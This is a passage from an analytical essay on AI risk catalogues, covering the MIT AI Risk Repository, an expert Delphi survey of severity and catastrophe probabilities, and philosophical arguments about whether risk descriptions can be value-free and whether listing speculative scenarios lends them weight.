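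Specialists already seemed worried about interactions among many agents, even though nearly all the general frameworks left the problem out. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked experts to score areas of research on AI reliability and security by importance and tractability, and work on these interactions consistently ranked highly. The survey ranked research topics, not dangers, and a high score may partly reflect how easy a topic is to study. The gap in the frameworks could still mislead non-specialists who rely on them, such as a bank's compliance officer.

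Listing a risk doesn't guarantee that it will be assessed either. When the MIT team later asked experts to rate all 24 subdomains, its severity scale had ten areas of harm, from physical injury to the loss of democratic norms. All ten concerned harm to people, property, institutions or the environment, and none covered harm to AI systems. The survey told experts rating AI welfare to use the column for human and civil rights and "adjust" it, which many found difficult. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that the team left these ratings out of its main figures and warned readers not to interpret the low scores as a verdict that the risk is unimportant. The team had its list long before it settled on a scale, but listing first did not prevent the problem, because someone still had to check that the scale covered everything on the list.

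### Whether early judgement narrows the search

The taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues comes close to a natural test of judging before listing, because they used likelihood to decide which anticipated risks to list. When the MIT team tried to sort the 1,725 risks with this taxonomy, the most common risks that didn't fit were failures of AI systems, attacks on them, and competition or poor governance among the people building them. Weidinger's team was writing only about language models, and that limit alone would have excluded much of the missing material, so we can't simply blame the early judgement for these gaps.

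Psychologists have tested the idea more directly, though not on AI risks. In *Applied Imagination* (1953), Alex Osborn, the advertising executive who popularised brainstorming, told groups to hold back all criticism until they had finished producing ideas. Meadow, Parnes and Reese (1959) then had people think up uses for ordinary objects such as a coat hanger. The subjects came up with more good ideas when asked to suspend judgement than when asked only for good ideas.

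Later work points the other way. In *The Liberating Role of Conflict in Group Creativity*, Nemeth and colleagues (2004) compared groups in the United States and France. They told some groups not to criticise and encouraged others to debate and criticise each other's ideas. The debating groups generally did better.

The two results are compatible. People who censor themselves before speaking lose ideas, but arguing aloud may produce new ones, since an objection can suggest another possibility. For example, a security engineer who is told that no thief could copy a large model over the company's network unnoticed may reply that an employee could carry it out on a disk, which adds a scenario to the list. If this is right, a team drawing up a catalogue should avoid discarding entries early but has no reason to ban discussion of how plausible they are. However, both experiments counted ideas,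 such as uses for a coat hanger, so they provide little evidence about whether a list of catastrophes contains the one that matters.

A catalogue compiled from other people's work is also limited by their judgements. The MIT team postponed judging likelihood and severity, but many of the authors it drew on did not. Any scenario that all 74 sets of authors left out as too far-fetched is also missing from the repository, however open-minded the team was when collecting.

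### One list, many priorities

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the repository's home page, offers the catalogue as a "common frame of reference" for researchers, developers, businesses, auditors and regulators. The project uses the categories to organise incidents and laws. It is hard to tell how far those outside users share the list while disagreeing about priorities, but the survey that supplied the AI welfare ratings gives a fair indication of whether people can do both.

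The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see how others answered and why, and may then revise their answers. The team recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025; 214 people completed all three. Everyone worked from the same definitions of the 24 subdomains but rated only those they claimed to know about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. For each risk, experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of severity according to how bad the harm might get by 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or an equivalent such as the worldwide collapse of democracy.

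The experts did this for two futures. In "business as usual", governments and companies add no new safeguards against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts. These five risks had the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
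| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The averages are nearly identical and the intervals overlap, so the order within this group means very little. Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. With pragmatic mitigations, five were still above 10 per cent (dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power), and none of the 24 fell below 5 per cent.

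These percentages may be too high. The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and in earlier research such specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting did. The monetary threshold for catastrophe is also fairly low. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths gave probabilities between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent for 2030. The team describes its figures as summaries of what experts believe, not measured frequencies.

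The answers to a separate question better support the claim that people can share a list without sharing priorities. The team showed everybody all 24 risks and asked which three worried them most. If the experts had chosen at random, about 12.5 per cent of them would have picked each risk. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got 26.8 per cent, so nearly three quarters of the panel left it out. Concentration of power followed with 23.5 per cent and disinformation with 22.1. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the worries but twentieth by severity.

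A common list also helped the team identify the kinds of disagreement among the experts. They differed about who is exposed to each risk, which better evidence could in principle settle. They also differed about who is responsible, which the team thinks more data would not settle, because the answer depends on how much blame one assigns to a distant cause. On severity, they disagreed mainly about how probable the worst outcomes are. If each expert had used a private list, the team could not have separated much of this disagreement from confusion over words.

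The panel's agreement on the list was weaker than it looks. The team gave the experts the 24 headings without asking them to approve the selection. Some objected anyway in their written comments. One argued that a lack of transparency only makes other risks worse and isn't a risk in itself, and another said much the same about multi-agent risks. The headings are also broad enough to hide differences. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers both a government's autonomous weapons and a lone criminal with an off-the-shelf program, so two experts could give it the same rating with different events in mind. An AI that helps somebody make a bioweapon fits under both that heading and "dangerous capabilities". People can easily accept a list of headings like these, but they might find it harder to agree on a list of scenarios, each with a starting condition and a course of events.

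### What a count of mentions measures

People will count a catalogue's entries, and the counts look like findings about the world. In the repository, 62 per cent of the risks arise after an AI system's release and 13 per cent before it. These percentages don't show which stage is more dangerous, because a thousand entries may describe nuisances while a single one describes the end of civilisation.

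The counts are imperfect even as a measure of how many people are worried. The repository includes three taxonomies by Weidinger and co-authors, from 2021, 2022 and 2023, two by Hendrycks and colleagues, and two by Wirtz and colleagues. A team that publishes several taxonomies can have the same risk counted more than once. Many of the 1,725 entries are also subcategories of other entries, so an author who divides privacy into six parts adds more to the total than one who lists it as a single risk.

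The MIT team knows this and writes that the right balance between stages would depend on evidence about frequency and severity, which its review did not collect. But the same paper suggests that regulators could use training requirements for the risks that come from human decisions and technical standards for the 42 per cent that come from AI systems. Matching remedies to causes in this way is reasonable. The percentage adds nothing to the suggestion, though, and a hurried reader could mistake it for the share of effort that technical standards deserve.

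Readers can also misjudge rare entries. The team argues that AI welfare deserves attention partly because only two documents mention it. Neglect can be a reason to look at a subject, but a risk may also be rare in the literature because most people who considered it found it unconvincing. One survey participant put the chance that AI systems will be able to suffer within the survey's horizon at about 1 in a million, and added that the suffering, if it occurred, could exceed that of all factory farming so far. Counting documents cannot help estimate either the probability or the scale of that suffering.

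### When to stop listing

A catalogue also has no natural end. The first version of the repository, in August 2024, had about 770 categories of risk from 43 documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's update lists additions of about 300 categories in December 2024, 600 in April 2025 and 200 in December 2025. If the temporal version of the thesis were taken literally, no one could have started judging yet.

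Compilers can stop when new material no longer changes the list, much as the reviewers stopped after 50 irrelevant records in a row. Between May 2024 and March 2025, half of the 44 documents that people recommended to the team met its criteria, but in the following nine months only 9 of 78 did. This suggests that the supply of new general frameworks may be running out, although the later recommendations may have been worse. A stopping rule like this also detects only when authors have begun to repeat one another, so if they all overlook the same risk, the list will stop changing without including it.

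The team has chosen to keep updating the repository. It reviews suggestions twice a year, dates each version, and promises to label the repository a static archive if the work ever stops. This is a sensible way to run a reference work, but anyone who wants to judge the risks has to start from one version, knowing that the list will change.

### Waiting for the second stage

The repository does not cover how likely or severe its risks are, or how they interact, and its compilers list this among its limitations. A sceptic might have predicted in 2024 that nobody would ever judge the risks, since cataloguing them is pleasant work that offends nobody, while ranking them implies that some researchers' subjects matter less than others.

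The prediction failed in this case. The Delphi study appeared in June 2026, 22 months after the first version of the repository. The project now has a policy of keeping the two stages separate. In its instructions for AI assistants, the MIT AI Risk Initiative tells them to use the repository for questions about which risks exist and the survey for questions about which matter most.

In the second stage, however, the experts rated only the 24 headings and left the 1,725 entries under them unrated. An official choosing between controls on military drones and controls on public chatbots will find one score for both. The team explains that a finer division would have overburdened the participants, who also had to rate how vulnerable seven groups of actors and 14 sectors of the economy were to each risk. Compilers of long catalogues rarely mention this problem. Each entry they add makes the list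 more complete but also adds to the work of judging it, until the judges rate only the headings.

The study also did not establish which safeguards would work or what they would cost. In an MIT Sloan article, Peter Slattery of the MIT team describes a key aim of the work as finding out "who needs to do what differently". The surveyed experts gave part of the answer, assigning most responsibility to governments, standards bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI, and considering users and the public the most vulnerable. But the ranking does not distinguish severe risks that are cheap to reduce from severe risks that nobody can reduce, and these call for different responses.

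Waiting to judge also carries risk. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the survey, notes that most established risk-management frameworks would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable and require action. The wait of twenty-two months was more than a third of that period. Governments and companies did not have to wait for MIT, and the survey might have taken longer if its designers had needed to draw up their own list. But if the experts are even roughly right about a few of those 18 risks, anyone who put off all judgement until the catalogue was in good order took a considerable gamble.

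## Whether a description of risk can be free of value judgements

Listing risks before judging them assumes that people can put off judgement, which many philosophers doubt. If they are right, a compiler who promises to leave value judgements for later has already made several in choosing the words, headings and entries.

They argue against the "value-free ideal" of science. Its defenders accept that values help scientists decide what to study. According to Ludwig (2015), in *Ontological Choices and the Value-Free Ideal*, they claim only that moral, political and other "non-epistemic" values should play no part in evaluating or justifying a theory. They allow "epistemic" values, such as explanatory power, in that role. Under this ideal, a researcher may study AI because she fears for her children, as long as she doesn't count that fear as evidence.

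### Words that describe and judge at once

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams called concepts such as treachery, brutality and courage "thick". Calling an act brutal both describes it, since a gentle act cannot be brutal, and condemns it. "Wrong" is thin by comparison, because calling an act wrong condemns it but gives almost no information about what happened. Hilary Putnam argued that nobody can separate the description from the judgement in a thick concept such as cruelty. On this view, a person who saw nothing bad in cruelty could not work out which new acts to call cruel.

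Applied to risk, the argument goes like this:

1. Anyone who describes risks has to use concepts such as risk, harm and safety.
2. These concepts are thick.
3. Nobody can split a thick concept into a neutral description and a separate judgement.
4. So anyone who describes risks makes value judgements.

In his doctoral thesis, *Thick Concepts in Practice* (2009), Niklas Möller analyses risk and safety as thick concepts, whose descriptive and evaluative sides have to be understood as a whole. He rejects the usual objection to the second premise, which defines risk as probability multiplied by harm and treats it as a quantity, like mass. A project summary on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research results, also concludes that risk and safety cannot be reduced to purely descriptive concepts.

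Road barriers show why the formula may not be enough. Steel cables between the lanes stop head-on collisions, but motorcyclists fear the cables will maim them. Sweden was installing more of these barriers while Norway had forbidden them. Suppose the cables save ten drivers for every motorcyclist they kill. The expected number of deaths falls, but whether the road has become "safer" depends partly on whether it is fair to protect drivers by endangering motorcyclists, which crash statistics can't settle.

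The third premise is easier to attack, because a compiler can avoid a thick word instead of splitting it. Instead of writing that a bank's software discriminates, she can write that it rejects 12 per cent of applicants from one district and 8 per cent of applicants with the same income and debts from another. Kaplan and Garrick's list of separate damages works the same way.

The word "risks" in a document's title carries some evaluation, since a compiler who lists the rejected applicants under it must think that their rejection matters. But this is a modest judgement. To call something a harm is to say that it counts against whatever caused it, which leaves open how much it counts and whether the benefits outweigh it. A sore arm is a harm of vaccination, but few people think it a reason to refuse the vaccine. Practically everybody also agrees that most of the outcomes listed in AI catalogues,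 such as engineered pandemics, are bad. The argument has more force when people disagree about whether an outcome is bad at all.

### Headings that serve a purpose

A compiler who has found neutral words still has to sort the entries. Ludwig's argument is about sorting, and he sets it out in premises, which in plainer words are these:

1. Whether a scientific statement is true depends on how scientists choose to divide up the world.
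2. Those choices depend on non-epistemic values.
3. If the truth of scientific statements therefore depends on non-epistemic values, people should reject the value-free ideal.

One of Ludwig's examples is the statement that the San Diego Zoo has two species of tiger. Suppose the zoo keeps Bengal and Sumatran tigers. They are one species under the most influential definition, because they can have fertile offspring together. They are two under another definition, which treats a species as the smallest group that biologists can tell apart and that shares a line of descent. Biologists have used both definitions for decades because each helps with different problems. For instance, the breeding definition let them separate two kinds of mosquito that look alike, and so explain where malaria occurred in Europe. Ludwig adds that this success impresses people partly because they care about malaria.

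A definition can also have financial consequences. The Alabama sturgeon is a critically endangered fish that lives only in a small stretch of the lower Alabama River. Recognising it as a distinct species would put it on the American list of endangered species and lead to protective measures, which an industrial group along the river strongly opposed. The dispute over its status lasted until a lawsuit in 2000 made protection mandatory.

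Counts of AI risks depend on definitions, since one author may list as a single risk what another lists as six. Headings also affect what people do next. Kunreuther (1982), in the seminar collection *Risk*, began his scheme for analysing rare disasters by defining the problem, and noted that the definition limits which types of policy seem relevant. Some headings, such as those on the European Union's disputed list of high-risk systems, also create legal duties.

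Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star made a broader version of this argument in *Sorting Things Out* (1999), a study of classifications from causes of death to race under apartheid. They argued that every category makes some people's point of view visible and hides somebody else's. One of their cases was a classification of nursing work, meant to get hospitals to recognise tasks that records usually left out. Listing a task, however accurately, brought nurses recognition but also gave managers something to measure and control.

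The best reply to Ludwig is that a compiler can state her definitions and claim only what follows from them. "There are two tiger species on one definition and one on the other" is true regardless of anyone's values. Ludwig grants that this reply is partly right but denies that scientists can always follow it. They would have to list every possible definition and then define the words in each one. They also need a definition before they can collect data. His example is research on domestic violence in the United States, where critics charged that earlier definitions were based mainly on white women's experience and that researchers had therefore ignored much of what happened to others.

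The worry about endless definitions is exaggerated, since people can use two or three definitions of a cyberattack well without having every possible one. Ludwig's third premise is also too hasty. In some cases, values help determine which question people ask but not its answer. The sturgeon's opponents could argue about the word "species", but their interests had no bearing on how many of the fish were left.

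Ludwig's argument about data is harder to answer, because later sorting cannot recover what the first compilers never recorded. The MIT team searched in English, so a risk described only in Hindi or Portuguese would be missing however readers rearranged the entries by cause or by harm.

### How much evidence an entry needs

Even with agreed words and headings, somebody has to decide which scenarios get in. The classic argument that values affect such decisions is by Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*:

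1. Scientists, in their work as scientists, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely.
3. So scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is a value judgement.

Rudner argued that people should demand much better evidence that a drug's dose of a poisonous ingredient is harmless than that a machine has stamped a batch of belt buckles properly. Philosophers now call the chance of being wrong in such judgements "inductive risk". In 2000, Heather Douglas extended the argument to work that scientists do long before they reach a conclusion. In research on the chemical dioxin, experts looking at the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which ones showed cancer. Counting borderline slides as cancer leads to more false alarms but fewer missed tumours.

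The compiler of a catalogue can also make two kinds of mistake: leaving out a real danger or including an imaginary one. Weidinger and colleagues left out anticipated risks that seemed too unlikely, whereas Yampolskiy included cosmic rays. The right threshold depends on how much worse it is to miss a catastrophe than to waste a reader's time, so no amount of data could show which of them chose correctly.

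Defenders of the value-free ideal could answer that it was never meant to cover listing. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas recounts how philosophers separated the context of discovery, where scientists come up with ideas, from the context of justification, where they test them, and held that only the testing had to rest on reason and evidence. Thinking up scenarios looks like discovery. This answer would save the ideal, but it wouldn't support the claim that the list itself is neutral.

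Richard Jeffrey gave the best-known reply to Rudner in 1956. He denied the first premise, arguing that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave the decisions to others. A doctor inoculating a child against polio does not have to be certain that the vaccine contains no live virus, and can act on a high probability. Jeffrey also pointed out that the same hypothesis matters in many different decisions, so the harm from being wrong about it varies. A lower probability would do if the vaccine were for laboratory monkeys. The compiler of a catalogue has the same problem, because they cannot know whether a school or an army will use it.

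Rudner anticipated the reply that scientists can simply report probabilities. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.9 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.9, and must still decide whether the evidence for that hypothesis is sufficient. Critics have found this unconvincing, because a person can have a degree of belief without accepting any claim about it. But Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments by distinguishing private from public decisions. An adviser whose private belief is vague still has to choose a public statement. Whether she rounds "somewhere around one in fifty" up or down may well depend on which error she would regret more.

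There is also a practical difficulty. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, observes that people turn many uncertain beliefs into full beliefs because this gives them a manageable picture of the world. Someone who attached a probability to every statement would have too many connected probabilities to use.

Jeffrey avoids value judgements by reporting likelihoods, but many compilers who want to list risks before judging them also want to postpone estimating likelihoods. A compiler who leaves likelihoods out needs a different argument that the list is free of value judgements.

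### Whether "possible" is a hedge

Betz's *In defence of the value free ideal* (2013) defends the ideal without relying on probabilities. Scientists can make their uncertainty explicit and weaken their claims until nobody could reasonably doubt them, for example by giving a range instead of a single figure or by stating what follows if some assumption holds. Once a claim is secure enough, the consequences of being wrong about it no longer affect whether to accept it, so Rudner's argument does not apply.

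Critics object that "reasonable doubt" is itself a standard that people set by weighing errors. Courts, for example, demand so much proof because convicting the innocent is worse than acquitting the guilty. The objection is fair for borderline claims, but it matters less for a claim so modest that people would accept it under any sensible weighing of errors.

An entry in a catalogue seems to be a claim of this sort, since "AI might cause X" is a very weak thing to assert. How weak it is depends on the meaning of "might":

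- The scenario may contain no contradiction. An AI program that arrives in a radio signal from space passes this test, and so does almost everything else.
- Nothing that people know may rule the scenario out. This excludes a little more, but it also rewards ignorance, because the less people know about a technology, the more they have to list.
- Somebody may have shown that each step can happen. This tells the reader something useful, but people can reasonably dispute the evidence for a step, so the claim is no longer beyond doubt.

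The safest hedges therefore do the least to explain why a scenario is on the list. If the test is that a scenario must not contradict itself, endlessly many scenarios qualify, so the compiler must have picked these few hundred for some other reason, probably because she thought them more likely, worse or more neglected than the rest. Betz's defence covers what an entry asserts, but not the decision to include it.

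The MIT team hedges differently, by reporting what others have written. Each entry in the repository records that certain authors described a certain risk, which anyone can check by opening the document. The team can report that two documents mention AI suffering without taking a view on whether AI systems can suffer. This is about as close to neutral as a catalogue gets, although the team still chose which documents to include, and the documents' authors made all the judgements that the team avoided.

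In *Is Risk Analysis Scientific?* (2014), Sven Ove Hansson and Terje Aven suggest where the remaining judgement belongs. They describe a chain from evidence to a body of accepted knowledge, then to a broad evaluation of the risk, the decision-makers' review, and the decision. Experts settle the evidence and the accepted knowledge as matters of fact. Officials handle the review and the decision, much as in the official separation of risk assessment from risk management. The broad evaluation requires scientific expertise, so experts must carry it out, but they must take the decision-makers' values into account.

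Hansson and Aven also distinguish the evidence scientists need to accept a claim from the evidence people need to act on it. For example, a toy company may sensibly withdraw a paint on evidence that no toxicologist would call conclusive. On their scheme, a description of how a stolen model could help an attacker belongs with accepted knowledge if its steps are well established. Choosing which partly established scenarios deserve an official's attention belongs with the broad evaluation. A catalogue usually contains both and seldom separates them clearly.

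### Four difficult entries

Some entries in the MIT repository are harder to describe neutrally than pandemics and power cuts. One is "governance failure", which is among its 24 subdomains. Calling something a failure is partly a value judgement, and a person who thinks that governments should leave AI alone will see no failure in a country without AI laws. The compiler can still rewrite the entry, for example by describing a country where no authority has the power to make a company withdraw a model, and where criminals then use a model that such an authority would have withdrawn. Supporters and opponents of regulation can both accept that this might happen. The rewriting also turns a complaint into a scenario, with a starting condition and a harm.

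Slowed innovation is a difficult case because the repository has no separate subdomain for rules that delay useful inventions. Suppose a licensing law delays a diagnostic tool by three years, and patients die whom the tool would have saved. This story has the same form as the one about the missing authority, and the deaths are as bad. A compiler could reasonably limit her subject to harm from AI and exclude harm from its absence. But Turchin and Denkenberger's grid has a column for harm from AI's absence, and ISO's definition of risk would let a company count lost opportunities as well. The choice matters politically because a legislator who works from the list will find the dangers of too little regulation but none of the dangers of too much.

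Job loss is easy to describe, but it is less clear when it is a harm. Statisticians can count the people who no longer have work without using any thick words. But a warehouse worker of 63 who leaves with a full pension may be delighted, while a colleague of 30 with a mortgage may be ruined. Kunreuther similarly observes that the size of a disaster's losses depends on "where one sits". A house fire, for example, is staggering for the family but hardly shows in national figures. A compiler can deal with much of this by continuing the scenario to the point where somebody goes hungry or loses a home. Some people will object that work also gives them status and purpose, so losing it is bad even on full pay, and a longer scenario won't resolve that dispute because it is about values.

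AI welfare is the clearest example in support of Rudner's argument. Even a sceptic can accept a hedged entry saying that if AI systems can suffer, people might make them suffer on an enormous scale. But compilers must still decide whether to include it. Two compilers could both accept the MIT survey participant's one-in-a-million estimate that AI systems will be able to suffer, and still disagree about listing the risk. One might list it because the suffering could be so vast, while the other might leave it out because officials have little time and should spend it on people. They agree about the probability and what would happen, so only their values can explain the difference.

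### How much people disagree about a shared list

If values shape what people see as a risk, people in different positions should disagree even when they have the same list. Two studies from 2025 are relevant to this, though neither asked people directly.

In *Who Sees the Risk?*, Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues (2025) compared the views of imaginary stakeholders in three uses of AI: deciding whether a patient needs surgery, driving a vehicle and blocking suspicious bank transactions. They had a language model, GPT-4o, name nine stakeholders for each use, such as surgeons, nurses and patients' relatives. For each stakeholder, they wrote a short description of the use and reworded it in six ways. A second program, also based on a language model, picked the relevant risks from IBM's catalogue of AI risks. They credited a stakeholder with a risk only if the program picked it under every wording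 that produced any risks. They recorded a conflict whenever at least two stakeholders differed over a risk.

There were conflicts over 20 of 30 risks (about 67%) for fraud detection, 14 of 25 (56%) for vehicles, and 10 of 47 (about 21%) for surgery. One stakeholder dropped out of the fraud detection case because the program found no risks for it.

The figures are weak evidence about real people, because every stakeholder was a phrase in a prompt. The measure also inflates disagreement, since a single dissenter among nine is enough for a conflict. Yadav and colleagues did not test how often the program would disagree with itself about the same stakeholder. The low figure for surgery, however, may understate disagreement. Under such a strict rule, most stakeholders lost most of their risks, and if all nine lost the same one, it counted as agreement. The study is still useful for showing how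 people can share a description and disagree about the risk. One stakeholder might see no risk in a system as long as a human reviews its decisions, while another might see a risk because they don't think the review is good enough.

News coverage is evidence about people, although it shows what they publish and not what they value. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles about AI published in six countries from January 2022 to October 2024. GPT-4o processed 31,252 articles and extracted 36,793 negative effects of AI from 12,385 of them. It then sorted the effects into the seven domains of the MIT repository. On 300 effects that the researchers had sorted by hand, the model's sorting matched theirs with a score of 0.90 out of 1 on a measure that combines false alarms and misses.

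The table gives the percentage of each country's articles that mentioned a risk in three of the domains. One article could count in several.

| Country | Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Malicious actors and misuse | Discrimination and toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6 | 32.5 | 24.2 |
| United States | 37.3 | 31.1 | 20.2 |
| United Kingdom | 36.8 | 38.0 | 21.2 |
| Australia | 34.5 | 38.6 | 20.5 |
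| India | 28.9 | 34.5 | 15.5 |
| Israel | 25.1 | 34.9 | 25.9 |

The differences between countries in these three domains are very unlikely to be due to chance, but countries did not differ significantly in privacy and security.

They also compared 69 American outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Outlets on the right mentioned socioeconomic and environmental harm in 25.7 per cent of their articles, compared with 36.7 per cent on the left and 40.2 per cent on the centre-right. Outlets on the right mentioned discrimination and toxicity (36.1 per cent against 24.9 per cent) and malicious use (43.1 per cent against 36.2 per cent) more often than those on the left.

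Right-wing and left-wing American outlets covered different things under the heading "discrimination". Right-wing outlets complained that an image generator had shown the founding fathers as people of colour and that chatbots were biased against conservatives. Left-wing outlets reported on mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour and on the wrongful arrest of a pregnant woman after a face-recognition error. "Discrimination" is a thick concept, and the two sides agreed that it was bad but disagreed about who suffered from it. The shared heading hid that disagreement, much as "privacy" hid two meanings in the catalogues. A reader who saw only the percentages might therefore conclude that the right worries more about discrimination than the left.

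These differences may also have causes other than values. Countries have different elections, scandals and industries to report on. The researchers could retrieve only 17.5 per cent of the articles they had identified, partly because of paywalls, and right-wing outlets supplied only about 460 of the 7,893 American articles. Still, even a compiler who copied every article faithfully would produce a different catalogue from newspapers in Johannesburg than from newspapers in Jerusalem.

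### Values without verdicts

The philosophers' arguments show that values influence how risks are described, but a description can still leave readers to judge the risks themselves. For the leaflet in a box of pills, somebody decided that hair loss counts as a side effect, grouped the effects by organ or by frequency, and chose how many reports of dizziness were enough to mention it. Values influenced all of these decisions. Yet patients still have to decide whether hair loss is worse than a migraine and whether to take the pills, and two patients who read the same leaflet can reasonably choose differently.

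The arguments from thick concepts, classification and inductive risk establish that values shape the wording, headings and contents of a catalogue of AI risks, but not that the catalogue must contain a verdict on how bad each risk is, whether anybody should accept it, or what governments should do. Where an entry does contain such a verdict, as "governance failure" does, the compiler can usually remove the verdict. In *Straightening the 'Value-Laden Turn'*, Stamenkovic (2023) similarly argues that scientists should minimise the influence of outside values when they accept or reject claims, even if they cannot exclude it.

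The temporal version of the listing-first thesis is therefore defensible only in a weaker form. A team can finish its list before ranking the entries, but it has to make some value judgements to compile the list. The logical version is barely affected, since it requires only that each scenario be described before anyone judges it.

The institutional version is harder to defend, because it is meant to keep the people who list risks from judging which ones matter. In the arrangement that Touzet and colleagues sketch, AI developers list the risks. A developer who honestly believes that job losses are a benefit, or that AI welfare is a fantasy, would leave that risk off the list, and regulators could not then apply society's limits to it.

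## Whether listing a speculative scenario already lends it weight

Someone compiling a list of risk scenarios can write "might" in front of every entry, judge none of them, and still leave readers more worried about a scenario. Philosophers argued about this effect in the 2000s in connection with nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. Its enthusiasts expected endless life and machines that read thoughts, and many ethicists had begun to debate whether people should welcome such things.

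### An "if" that turns into a "then"

Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, accused both sides of that debate of the same sleight of hand. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Somebody describes a technology that may never exist, such as a treatment that stops ageing.
2. They work out what would follow if it did exist. Societies would have to decide, for instance, who has a right to the treatment.
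3. They present this consequence as a problem that people must deal with now, and the "if" drops out.
4. People have only a limited amount of ethical concern to spend.
5. So whatever they spend on the imagined technology is lost to technologies that already exist.

Nordmann calls the third step a "foreshortening of the conditional". His most extreme example starts with the fair claim that if people could abolish ageing, withholding the treatment might amount to murder. Some advocates shorten this to the claim that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder, however unlikely that research is to succeed.

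Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a technology has a 2 per cent chance of arriving within thirty years, and a 50 per cent chance of doing great harm if it arrives. The chance of harm is then 1 per cent, but somebody who forgets the "if" will plan as though it were 50. Putting the "if" back corrects the error but doesn't reduce the risk to zero, and a 1 per cent chance of a large enough disaster may still deserve attention. Nordmann complains that few people try to find out how likely the technology is to arrive. He contrasts this with global warming, where people established that the trend was real before they looked for ways to stop it.

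One of Nordmann's cases is a workshop on links between brains and computers. In 2002, immobilised patients with implanted electrodes could transmit 2 bits a minute. By 2006 they could transmit 40, or about five letters. The draft minutes noted that if progress continued at this rate, patients might match the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that spelling by concentration was not the start of a trend toward transmitting thoughts. Both sides turned out partly right. In 2023 two American teams reported implants that turned patients' attempts to speak into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, roughly half the speed of conversation. But the devices pick up the brain's commands to the speech muscles, not thoughts.

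The last two steps are claims about how people divide their attention, and Nordmann offers no measurements to support them. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested something close to them in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*. In three online experiments with 10,800 people, participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its present harms, or about its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, so mentioning a scenario did lend it weight. But they remained just as concerned about present harms, which worried them more than catastrophe did. People may be able to take on a new worry without giving up an old one, but their working hours are limited. An ethicist who spends a year on immortality can't spend the same year on deep-brain stimulation, which already alters patients' moods and is Nordmann's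 example of a neglected technology.

### Exploring without advising

In *Ethics, speculation, and values*, Roache (2008) replied that a ban on overly speculative scenarios would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important ethical projects. A dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980 illustrates the first half of this reply. A technology is easiest to change when it is new, which is also when people know least about its effects. If ethicists wait until the effects are known, their advice will often come after companies have built the factories and the technology is harder to change.

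Nordmann answers that ethicists can examine the promises researchers make today, asking how credible they are and whether they would solve a problem people actually have, without having to imagine the world that would result. This works well for immortality, which people actively promote, but less well for accidents and side effects, which nobody seeks funding to cause. For example, no research proposal would include Critch and Russell's economy of automated companies.

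Michelfelder (2011), in *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines*, adds that speculation can bring out values people would otherwise neglect and raise questions nobody would otherwise ask. That is plausible, but it is a better reason to speculate than to act on the results.

Armin Grunwald, a German philosopher of technology, built a position on this difference in 2010 and developed it in a later book chapter. He concedes to Nordmann that ethical judgements about future technology depend on knowledge about the future, and risk being arbitrary where that knowledge is mostly speculation. Grunwald therefore says that reflection on speculative futures can never count as applied ethics, the branch of philosophy that helps people decide what to do. He argues that philosophers should still study such futures, but as "explorative philosophy", which examines what a vision means, what it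 implies about human beings and how well founded it is.

On this view, a philosopher can ask what "stopping ageing" would involve, which of its assumptions biologists have tested, and why people find it attractive, but she should not tell a health ministry to fund or forbid it. Nordmann similarly does not object to thought experiments. He says that philosophers take them seriously enough to learn from them but not to believe them.

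Grunwald's proposal supports only part of the thesis that listing should come before judging. He would put off advice, which rests on value judgements, but he wants people to examine from the start how well founded a vision is. A catalogue that postponed both would not meet his standard.

His proposal also depends on readers noticing which kind of work they are reading. Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, is fairly optimistic about this. He agrees with Nordmann about the dangers of talk about the future but thinks Nordmann treats all of it as an attempt to know what is coming. Urueña distinguishes predictivist, strategic, exploratory and critical-hermeneutic approaches. The last examines how people construct their pictures of the future and lets them argue about whether those pictures are plausible and desirable. A workshop that presents three incompatible futures can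 hardly be predicting all of them, but a newspaper that reports only the most frightening one can still make it look like a prediction.

### The same argument about AI catastrophes

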